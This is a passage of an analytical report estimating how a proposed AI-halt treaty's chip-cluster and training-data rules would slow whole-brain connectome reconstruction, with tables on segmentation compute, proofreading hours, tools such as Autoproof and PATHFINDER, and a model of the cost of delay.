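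E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops protein barcodes for tracing neurons, expects newer methods such as shape descriptors to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper than the Wellcome Trust estimated.

### When a project needs a declared facility

The MIRI draft's rule applies to any covered chip cluster, meaning one with more capacity than 16 H100s. Clusters of 16 H100s, 243 T4s or 50 A100s are therefore allowed anywhere. The next table shows how long these clusters would take at the measured speeds. The U-Net column is for T4s, and its ranges run from Wu and colleagues' voxel size to 10-nanometre voxels. The flood-filling column is for A100s.

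| Project | Tissue | U-Net | Flood-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fly | 0.054 mm³ | About 9 days, for its actual 160 trillion voxels | 11 months |
| Piece of cortex like H01 or MICrONS | 1 mm³ | 2 to 8 weeks | 17 years |
| Harvard's planned part of a mouse brain | 10 mm³ | 4 to 18 months | 170 years |
| Whole mouse brain | 500 mm³ | 18 to 74 years | 8,400 years |
| Whole human brain | 1.2 million mm³ | Over 40,000 years | 20 million years |

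In a year, a laboratory using a U-Net can segment between 7 and 28 cubic millimetres outside a declared facility. With flood-filling, the limit is about 0.06 cubic millimetres, or one fly brain. The H01 reconstruction used flood-filling and would have needed a declared facility, but a reconstruction of similar size made with a boundary-predicting model might not have.

At present speeds, processing a whole mouse brain would take more than 16 H100s with either design. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could image the brain in about four years, producing 4 billion voxels a second. Keeping pace would take about 4,500 T4s, equivalent to 300 H100s. Better software could change this, because the small U-Net would need only a few months on 16 H100s if it ran at half their peak speed. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the rule would have a strong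 incentive to develop such software.

Splitting the chips between sites would not normally avoid the rule, because the MIRI draft counts networked chips together wherever they are. In Wu and colleagues' system, a local workstation and machines in two companies' data centres took blocks of tissue from a shared online queue. A larger version would still be a single covered cluster, even though the machines never needed to exchange results with one another.

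It is less clear how the rule applies if a laboratory posts hard disks to ten separate sites, each with 16 H100s. The sites would not be networked, but the draft forbids governments from splitting up chips to evade the rule. Segmentation is unusually easy to divide between sites, so a licence should count all the chips used on one specimen together.

Using ordinary processors would not clearly avoid the draft's restrictions either. Wu and colleagues' four-core machines each processed 105,000 voxels a second at the same cost per voxel as the T4, and about 36,000 of them could segment a mouse brain in a year at the voxel size used in that study. The draft's definition of AI chips can include other hardware that is effective for AI, and its examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer.

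Owners could keep their chips when moving into a declared facility. According to Scher and colleagues, a large data centre could stay where it is under private ownership, and the owner of a smaller cluster could use it remotely after moving it. Governments would update their registers of chips at least every 90 days, and a laboratory would have to get approval and give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips.

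Moving the images could be harder. At one byte per voxel, a mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometres takes up 500 petabytes, which would take nearly 13 years to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction, which would cut the transfer to about five weeks. For a human brain, they suggest processing the images beside the microscopes. The imaging centre would then have to be a declared facility, and it might need to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it.

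Storing the raw images of a whole brain is affordable for a mouse brain but not yet for a human one. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* assumes coarser voxels of 18 nanometres and estimates that the hard disks would cost about $940,000 for a mouse brain and $2.3 billion for a human brain, at 2023 prices.

### Restrictions inside a declared facility

Inspectors in a declared facility could use cameras and measure the chips' power use, heat and network traffic. The technical body could also limit the chips' bandwidth, speed or numerical precision. Scher and colleagues designed these limits mainly to prevent large-scale training while allowing inference.

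Limits on bandwidth between chips would do little harm to segmentation. *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019) explains that, in the simplest case, software can divide a large image into blocks and process each one independently. *Petascale neural circuit reconstruction* describes a pipeline for mouse visual cortex that used distributed and cloud computing in this way. Later steps must still join neurons across block boundaries, but they handle much less data than the original images contain.

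A limit on the connection between the chips and their storage would matter more, and would slow the most efficient networks most. An H100 at half speed could process 7 million voxels a second with the 2016 flood-filling network, 250 million with the 2016 boundary-predicting network, and at least 4 billion with the small U-Net. At one byte per voxel, reading the images would require 0.06, 2 and at least 32 gigabits per second, respectively. If the facility allowed each chip 1 gigabit per second, the flood-filling network would run normally, the boundary-predicting network would run at half its potential speed, and the small U-Net would run at about a thirtieth of its potential speed or less.

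Saving the results could take even more bandwidth. Wu and colleagues stored three affinities per voxel at 32 bits each, or 12 bytes for every byte of image. At that rate, the affinities for a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would take up 6 exabytes. A laboratory could avoid most of this traffic by turning the affinities into fragments on the machine that produced them, or cut it to a quarter by storing each affinity in 8 bits.

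Rules on precision could be more burdensome. The draft would allow such rules as a way to distinguish AI from other work, since modern AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. If a facility permitted only 32-bit arithmetic, a segmentation network would still work, but an H100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit operations is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. Processing a mouse brain could then take up to thirty years instead of two. If a facility instead required 8-bit arithmetic, the laboratory would have to convert its network and test it again on labelled tissue, because rounding inside the network could blur faint membranes.

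None of these bandwidth limits would reliably stop a laboratory from training a segmentation network in the facility. The LICONN network has about 1.1 million parameters, so each chip would have to exchange about 4.4 megabytes per training step, or 0.12 gigabits per second at the 3.4 steps per second implied by its schedule. The same limits would severely hamper training a large language model across many chips, so a facility could let segmentation laboratories retrain their networks without lifting them.

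The most disruptive power in Article VII is switching the chips off. If the technical body decides that it can't verify what a cluster is doing, the chips must stay off until it can. A mouse project would run for years, so the laboratory should agree on a verification method before imaging begins.

That method would also have to guard against a laboratory using its licence as cover for other work, since a whole-brain project is a legitimate reason to hold hundreds of chips. Inspectors could compare the amount of tissue processed with the chip time used. Theoretical estimates would be too loose, because the measured flood-filling speed was about 60 times lower than the estimate based on FLOP. A timed trial on the facility's own chips would give a better standard. Inspectors could also rerun random blocks to confirm that the laboratory did the work it declared. Only continuous monitoring could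 show whether the chips were also being used for something else.

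## How much the limits would slow reconstruction

Limits on training will delay a project only if they affect its slowest step. For a whole mouse brain, that step is proofreading. The delay from a licence therefore depends mainly on its rules for the networks that find and correct errors.

### The slowest step

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years if each recorded 200 million voxels a second around the clock. They give 100 to 200 million as the usual range after allowing for downtime and sample changes, and at the low end imaging would take eight years. They also scale up from the Allen Institute's plan to image 10 cubic millimetres, which gives 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, about three times as much machine time as the first estimate. In an earlier project, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, five microscopes took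 almost six months to image one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that pace, twenty microscopes would need about 60 years for a whole brain.

Computing can keep up with the microscopes, since a U-Net running on the equivalent of about 300 H100s could segment the images as fast as twenty machines produce them. Proofreading depends on people:

years = neurons × hours per neuron / (proofreaders × 2,000)

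A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. At 3.5 hours of proofreading each, they would take 245 million hours. The male fly project had 29 proofreaders. A team of 1,000 working full-time, at 2,000 hours a year each, would need 122 years to proofread the mouse brain.

Proofreading would also cost far more than imaging. In a 2023 report cited by Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The Trust expected the whole map to take up to 17 years. Finishing 245 million hours of proofreading in that time would take about 7,200 people.

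Zanichelli and colleagues write in their chapter on the mouse that manual proofreading still makes up more than 95 per cent of a project's cost. But in their overview, they write that the latest AI methods have reduced proofreading to about the cost of imaging, which makes it affordable to reconstruct volumes of around a cubic millimetre. If proofreading a whole brain would also cost about as much as imaging it, a licence that permits those methods would hardly slow the project.

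Even old segmentation networks save an enormous amount of work. Before laboratories had them, people outlined each neurite by hand, which took 200 to 400 hours per millimetre according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*. One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains at least 5 kilometres of axons and dendrites, so outlining them all would take one to two billion hours. That is at least four times the 245 million hours estimated for proofreading the whole brain. None of the halt proposals would force laboratories back to manual outlining, because they could still run the segmentation networks they already have.

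### How long one neuron takes

The figure of over 3.5 hours per neuron for experts correcting H01, the piece of human cortex, comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who cite no source for it. In the main text of the H01 paper, Shapson-Coe and colleagues report the number of corrections instead of hours. The average for 104 proofread cells was 504 corrections of splits and 257 of merges per cell, excluding dendritic spines.

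If 761 corrections took 3.5 hours, each one took less than 17 seconds on average. That is plausible for an obvious join but very fast for separating two merged neurons. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Autoproof* that a proofreader working on the male fly could deal with about 200 loose fragments a day, or one every 2.4 minutes in an eight-hour day. At that speed, an H01 cell would take about 30 hours. Finding where a loose fragment belongs is one of the slower tasks, so an H01 cell probably takes between 3.5 and 30 hours.

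H01 may also be a poor guide to a whole brain. The sample is only 0.17 millimetres thick, so most of its neurons are cut off at its edges. A neuron in a complete brain has much more axon to check.

Other sources give very different numbers. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, lets people proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, according to Schons, and reduces the work about 80-fold. Without it, they would proofread about 840 cubic micrometres an hour, and a mouse brain of 500 billion cubic micrometres would take about 600 million hours.

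| Basis | Hours per neuron | Hours for 70 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Male fly: 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons | 0.5 | 37 million |
| Figure quoted for H01 | 3.5 | 245 million |
| Proofreading speed without PATHFINDER | 8.5 | 600 million |
| Schons's figure for a mouse neuron | 40 or more | At least 2.8 billion |

The fly figure is a lower limit, because fly neurons are much smaller and branch less. The Wellcome Trust's budget helps narrow down the other estimates. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, 245 million hours would cost $7.4 billion and 600 million hours $18 billion, both within the Trust's range. Forty hours per neuron would cost $1,200 per neuron, close to another of Schons's figures, $1,000 per rodent neuron for proofreading alone. But the total would be $84 billion, four times the top of the Trust's range.

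Part of the disagreement may come from different standards of completeness. Proofreaders of MICrONS, the piece of mouse visual cortex, had made 1,046,656 edits by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They proofread some cells much more thoroughly than others, depending on what each study needed. If every neuron in a mouse brain needed as many edits as an H01 cell, the total would be 53 billion, about 50,000 times the MICrONS total.

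### Software that reduces proofreading

Most of the mistakes that people correct come from the step that joins fragments, not from the network that makes them. The 104 proofread cells in H01 consisted of 365,404 fragments, only 13 of which contained a merge error, so nearly all the merge errors arose when software joined the fragments. Shapson-Coe and colleagues produced two versions of this step. The more cautious one reduced merge corrections from 400 to 257 per cell but raised split corrections from 238 to 504. Adjusting a threshold trades one kind of correction for the other, but joining fragments more accurately can reduce both. A licence that covered only the first segmentation would therefore exclude the networks that save the most time.

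Autoproof, the tool that made 200,000 automatic joins in the male fly, learns this judgement from proofreaders. In a task called focused merging, software shows a person two segments that might belong together, and the person decides whether to join them. Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 40,000 of these decisions. The network's input is a cube of tissue about a micrometre on a side, with masks marking the two segments and any nearby synapses. The synapses help because a real nerve ending usually has one, so a fragment that stops without one has probably broken off.

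The researchers tested the network on 20,000 other decisions, in which people had joined 20 per cent of the pairs. They combined its score with two further measures, the shape of the joined segments and whether both connect to the same neurons. The combination achieved precision and recall of at least 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 pairs, 200 should be joined. With precision and recall both at 90 per cent, the software would select 200 pairs, 180 of them correctly. A person who checked only those 200 would find 90 per cent of the joins with 20 per cent of the work, and could still reject the 20 wrong ones. The paper's conclusion gives a 20 per cent reduction in time, but this calculation and the abstract both give 80 per cent.

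That saving applies only to focused merging. This task does not include correcting merge errors, which usually take longer to fix than splits, or working out where a fragment with no obvious neighbour belongs. If, for illustration, focused merging made up a third of all proofreading, Autoproof would shorten the whole job by 27 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also ran the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. They had proofreaders review 2,000 of the proposed joins, then chose a threshold with an expected error rate below 3 per cent, so up to 6,000 of the 200,000 automatic joins may be wrong. Making the same joins by hand would have taken about four person-years. The automatic joins raised the share of connections with both ends on identified neurons by 1.3 percentage points. This made the map more complete but did not shorten the project, because people would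 otherwise have left these fragments alone.

Schons explains that one of PATHFINDER's networks learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of human-verified examples. When software proposes a join, this network scores how closely the result resembles a neuron, and PATHFINDER rejects implausible joins that people used to have to review. Nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain, so the 80-fold gain is a projection from smaller volumes. A university might also find this gain hard to reproduce, since Google built the tool and may be one of the organisations that a halt agreement monitors most closely.

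RoboEM's network steers along a neurite through the image volume, avoiding membranes, so it can continue where a segmentation has stopped. Its developers at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research estimated in 2024 that the computing costs about 400 times less than correcting the same errors by hand. RoboEM would comply with a strict data rule because it learns only from electron micrographs, but it would break a licence that required a fixed movement rule because the network determines the direction.

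NEURD corrects merge errors using hand-written rules about what neurons look like. These rules need no training data, so a laboratory could adapt NEURD to new tissue even under a ban on all training. Huang and colleagues consider it complementary to Autoproof.

**Probe-EM**, the tool built on a version of SAM 2 adapted to electron micrographs, starts from a segment that the user selects. Software reduces the segment to a skeleton and looks for other fragments within 500 nanometres of each loose end. If two fragments lie in the same slice, the model tries to outline each one starting from the other, and the tool counts them as connected if enough attempts succeed, for example four out of five. If the gap runs between slices, the model treats the slices as frames of a video and follows the neurite through five of them. Without this step, the tool recovered only 2 per cent of the missing neurite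 in a test on five neurons from each of two tracing tasks.

Jiang and colleagues timed three experienced annotators as each proofread five neurons from part of the mouse hypothalamus. The average time fell 35 per cent, from 38.1 to 24.6 minutes. They report 33.4 per cent, which is the average of the three annotators' individual savings. Those savings ranged from 19 to 45 per cent, so a larger study could easily produce a different average. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, also rose from 0.865 to 0.922.

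People still had to check the results. When the tool traced neurons from the cell body on its own, it recovered 71 per cent of the missing neurite, but 44 per cent of what it added was wrong. SAM 2 without adaptation recovered 49 per cent, and 69 per cent of its additions were wrong.

General AI models could also act as proofreaders. In 2025 researchers at MIT published ConnectomeBench, which uses pictures of segments from MICrONS and FlyWire to test whether language models that can read images can identify a segment's type, choose the correct join and detect merge errors. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the correct join 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most struggled to detect merge errors. These models are now several generations old, so a laboratory could expect better results today.

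A laboratory could still use whatever general models existed when the halt began, because the MIRI draft preserves access to existing AI applications. But none of the three data rules suggested earlier would let it fine-tune those models on proofreading decisions, because the models were trained on text.

The table shows whether a laboratory could retrain each tool for new tissue under a rule that permits only electron micrographs and their labels as training data.

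| Tool | Measured or estimated gain | Retraining under an EM-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autoproof | 80 per cent less work on focused merging, for 90 per cent of the joins | Allowed if proofreaders' decisions count as labels |
| PATHFINDER | About 80 times less proofreading | Allowed if verified neuron shapes count as labels and the neurons came from electron micrographs |
| RoboEM | Computing about 400 times cheaper than manual correction | Allowed, if the licence lets a network steer |
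| NEURD | No comparable figure | No training needed |
| Probe-EM | 33.4 per cent less manual time for three people | Forbidden, because SAM 2 learned from everyday images |
| General language models | 75 to 85 per cent correct on joins in 2025 | Forbidden |

The tools with the largest gains learned only from electron micrographs and people's corrections of them. The rule's wording affects these tools more than its principle does. Autoproof, for example, also uses synapse counts and sets of points sampled from each segment. A rule that allowed training only on "images" would exclude both inputs, though they made the tool only slightly more accurate.

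### Barcodes that label each neuron

A laboratory can also reduce errors by making neurons easier to tell apart. In PRISM, a method from E11 Bio, viruses carry the genes for 18 proteins into brain tissue, and each neuron produces its own combination of them. The team expands the tissue fivefold, stains the proteins in several rounds and photographs them with a light microscope. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the piece between them is missing.

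If each protein is either present or absent, 18 of them allow 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. A mouse brain has about 270 neurons for each combination, so a barcode alone cannot identify a neuron. But it can usually show which nearby fragments belong to the same neuron. Suppose the trace of an axon breaks off and software finds 1,000 other fragments that might continue it. If all combinations were equally common, the chance that any of the wrong fragments shared the axon's barcode would be about 0.4 per cent.

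Zanichelli and colleagues describe a demonstration of PRISM on about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. PRISM matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres and made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. The single-colour images also came from light microscopy, so the result does not show that PRISM needs an eighth of the proofreading that electron microscopy does.

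Delivery is the biggest obstacle to using barcodes on a whole brain. The viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, but one that laboratories can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The proteins also spread unevenly inside a neuron, so the far end of an axon may show a slightly different barcode from the cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues consider barcoding a whole brain currently impossible.

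Barcodes make a project less dependent on neural networks but do not replace the networks, because software still has to separate the neurites in each image and read their colours. An EM-only rule would therefore block a method that might reduce the need for better AI.

### Four regimes for a mouse brain

How much a licence slows reconstruction depends on what new training achieves, which is uncertain. The estimate below therefore uses two cases, both with 1,000 full-time proofreaders. It starts from 3.5 hours per neuron and compares four regimes:

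- **No new training.** Laboratories use only networks that exist when the halt begins, and people spend 3.5 hours on each neuron.
- **New networks trained only on electron micrographs.** In the cautious case, they reduce proofreading fivefold. This extends Autoproof's saving on one task to the whole job, which no experiment supports. In the optimistic case, PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour holds for the whole brain.
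- **Wider data.** Tools like Probe-EM cut the remaining time by another third. This extends a result from three people to every proofreader, and assumes that the saving still applies after other software has fixed the easiest errors.
- **No limits.** New general AI models take over nine-tenths of what is left. This figure is purely illustrative.

| Regime | Cautious case, hours | Cautious case, years | Optimistic case, hours | Optimistic case, years |
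|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 245 million | 122 | 245 million | 122 |
| New EM-only networks | 49 million | 24.5 | 7.4 million | 3.7 |
| Wider data | 33 million | 16.3 | 5.0 million | 2.5 |
| No limits | 3.3 million | 1.6 | 0.5 million | 0.2 |

People can proofread one part of a brain while microscopes image the next. Berg and colleagues worked this way on the male fly, repeating their main procedures for the right hemisphere, the left hemisphere and the nerve cord as each became available. A project run this way takes about as long as the slower of the two steps. If imaging takes four years and proofreading takes less, speeding up proofreading does not shorten the project.

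In the optimistic case, reconstruction would take about four years under all three regimes that allow training, so an EM-only rule would add no delay. In the cautious case, an EM-only rule would add eight years compared with allowing wider data and about 20 compared with no limits. A ban on all training would add around a century in either case, far more than the choice of data rule would.

The estimate in the first row could be too low or too high. The H01 networks were trained on H01, and an older network may leave more errors in tissue it was not trained on. If it left twice as many, proofreading would take 245 years. But a laboratory that prepared and imaged a brain exactly as Google's partners did might be able to use the finished PATHFINDER without retraining. A ban on training would then mainly harm projects with new species, stains or microscopes.

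The number of proofreaders changes the result just as much. With 10,000 proofreaders, a project without new training would take 12 years, while projects under the other three regimes would finish within the four years of imaging, even in the cautious case. At $30 an hour, proofreading for the 12-year project would cost $7.4 billion. A project with enough money could therefore avoid most of the delay by hiring more proofreaders, but few funders have ever considered spending that much on a single map.

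A longer time per neuron has the opposite effect. At 8.5 hours per neuron, a project with 1,000 proofreaders would take about 300 years without new training, 60 with new EM-only networks in the cautious case and 40 with wider data. The optimistic results would stay the same because they are calculated from the volume of tissue.

Budget may be a tighter limit than time. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) uses $1 billion as the threshold at which a mouse connectome becomes affordable. Imaging would take about $250 million of that, leaving $750 million, or $11 per neuron, which pays for about 20 minutes of proofreading at $30 an hour. Proofreading would fit the budget at PATHFINDER's speed, which works out at 6 minutes per neuron, but not at the 42 minutes that would remain after a fivefold gain. Wider data would reduce that cautious case to 28 minutes, which is still over budget.

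Barcodes could replace tools like Probe-EM in the third regime. If an eightfold gain in tracing accuracy cut proofreading to an eighth, the work would fall from 245 million hours to 31 million, or 15 years for 1,000 people. That is close to the cautious result for wider data, and barcodes need no general vision model. The estimate also assumes that PRISM will work across a whole brain.

The fourth regime is mainly a benchmark, since it assumes training that a halt is meant to prevent. The estimate omits the limits on model size and compute because the available evidence suggests that larger segmentation networks make only slightly fewer errors.

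Existing tools are too slow to reconstruct a human brain under any of the regimes. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 18 billion hours, or almost 900 years for 10,000 proofreaders. Finishing in four years would require a further speedup of more than 200-fold. How much a licence would slow a human connectome therefore depends on whether researchers could achieve that speedup with networks trained only on tissue, and it can't be estimated from existing tools.

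### What a delay would cost

For people who want a halt partly to give emulation time to mature, a delay matters if the halt might collapse first. A simple model gives an upper limit on what finishing sooner is worth. It assumes that the halt collapses at a constant rate h per year, so the probability that it lasts at least t years is e^(−ht).

Suppose a faster project takes T years and a slower one takes T + D. If the halt lasts longer than T + D, both finish in time. If it collapses before T, neither does. Speed makes a difference only if the collapse comes between the two dates, and the probability of this is

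e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + D)) ≤ D / (eT).

For a short delay, the left side is roughly hD × e^(−hT). This is largest when h = 1/T, that is, when the expected life of the halt equals the time needed to finish. Speed is unimportant if the halt is very stable or almost certain to collapse before either project is done.

If a project needs 20 years and a licence condition adds one, the resulting loss is at most 1 / (2.718 × 20), or 1.8 percentage points. The loss would be 0.8 points if the halt had an expected life of 100 years, and 0.3 points if it had an expected life of 5 years.

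The model comes from a debate about whether to fund emulation research before advanced AI exists. There, in a scenario where advanced AI had already arrived and needed 12 months to build an emulation, a $100 million investment brought emulation forward by an estimated 0.3 months. That added at most 0.9 percentage points to the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed.

The formula is most useful for short delays. In the cautious case above, an EM-only rule lengthens the project from 16.3 to 24.5 years. The formula gives a limit of 18 percentage points, but the exact maximum is 15. A ban on all training would add a century, for which the formula gives a meaningless limit of more than 100 per cent.

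The model's assumptions also matter. A real halt might be most fragile at particular moments, such as a change of government or a treaty renewal date. If everyone knew that the agreement would expire in 20 and a half years, a one-year delay would cause an otherwise successful 20-year project to fail. The model also treats emulation as worthless until it is complete, although a partial map could be useful to neuroscientists.

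Another assumption, that a year's delay to the connectome would delay emulation by a year, is doubtful. Zanichelli and colleagues regard inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and most connectomes lack the molecular information that models need. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a shortage of experimental data of all kinds, including recordings of living brains, as the main barrier. If those recordings took 30 years and the connectome 25, finishing the connectome eight years sooner would not bring emulation any closer.

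Finally, the model assumes that the licence has no effect on how long the halt lasts. A looser licence could make the halt less stable, for instance by giving other industries a reason to demand their own exemptions. The same mathematics shows how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. The faster project has a better chance only if

h₁ × T < h₀ × (T + D),

where h₀ is the yearly risk under the strict licence and h₁ the risk under the looser one. The gain disappears when the looser licence raises the risk by a fraction D/T. If a licence condition adds one year to a 20-year project, dropping it is therefore worthwhile only if this raises the yearly risk of collapse by less than 5 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to less than 5.25. Allowing wider data in the cautious case would remain worthwhile until the risk rose by half.
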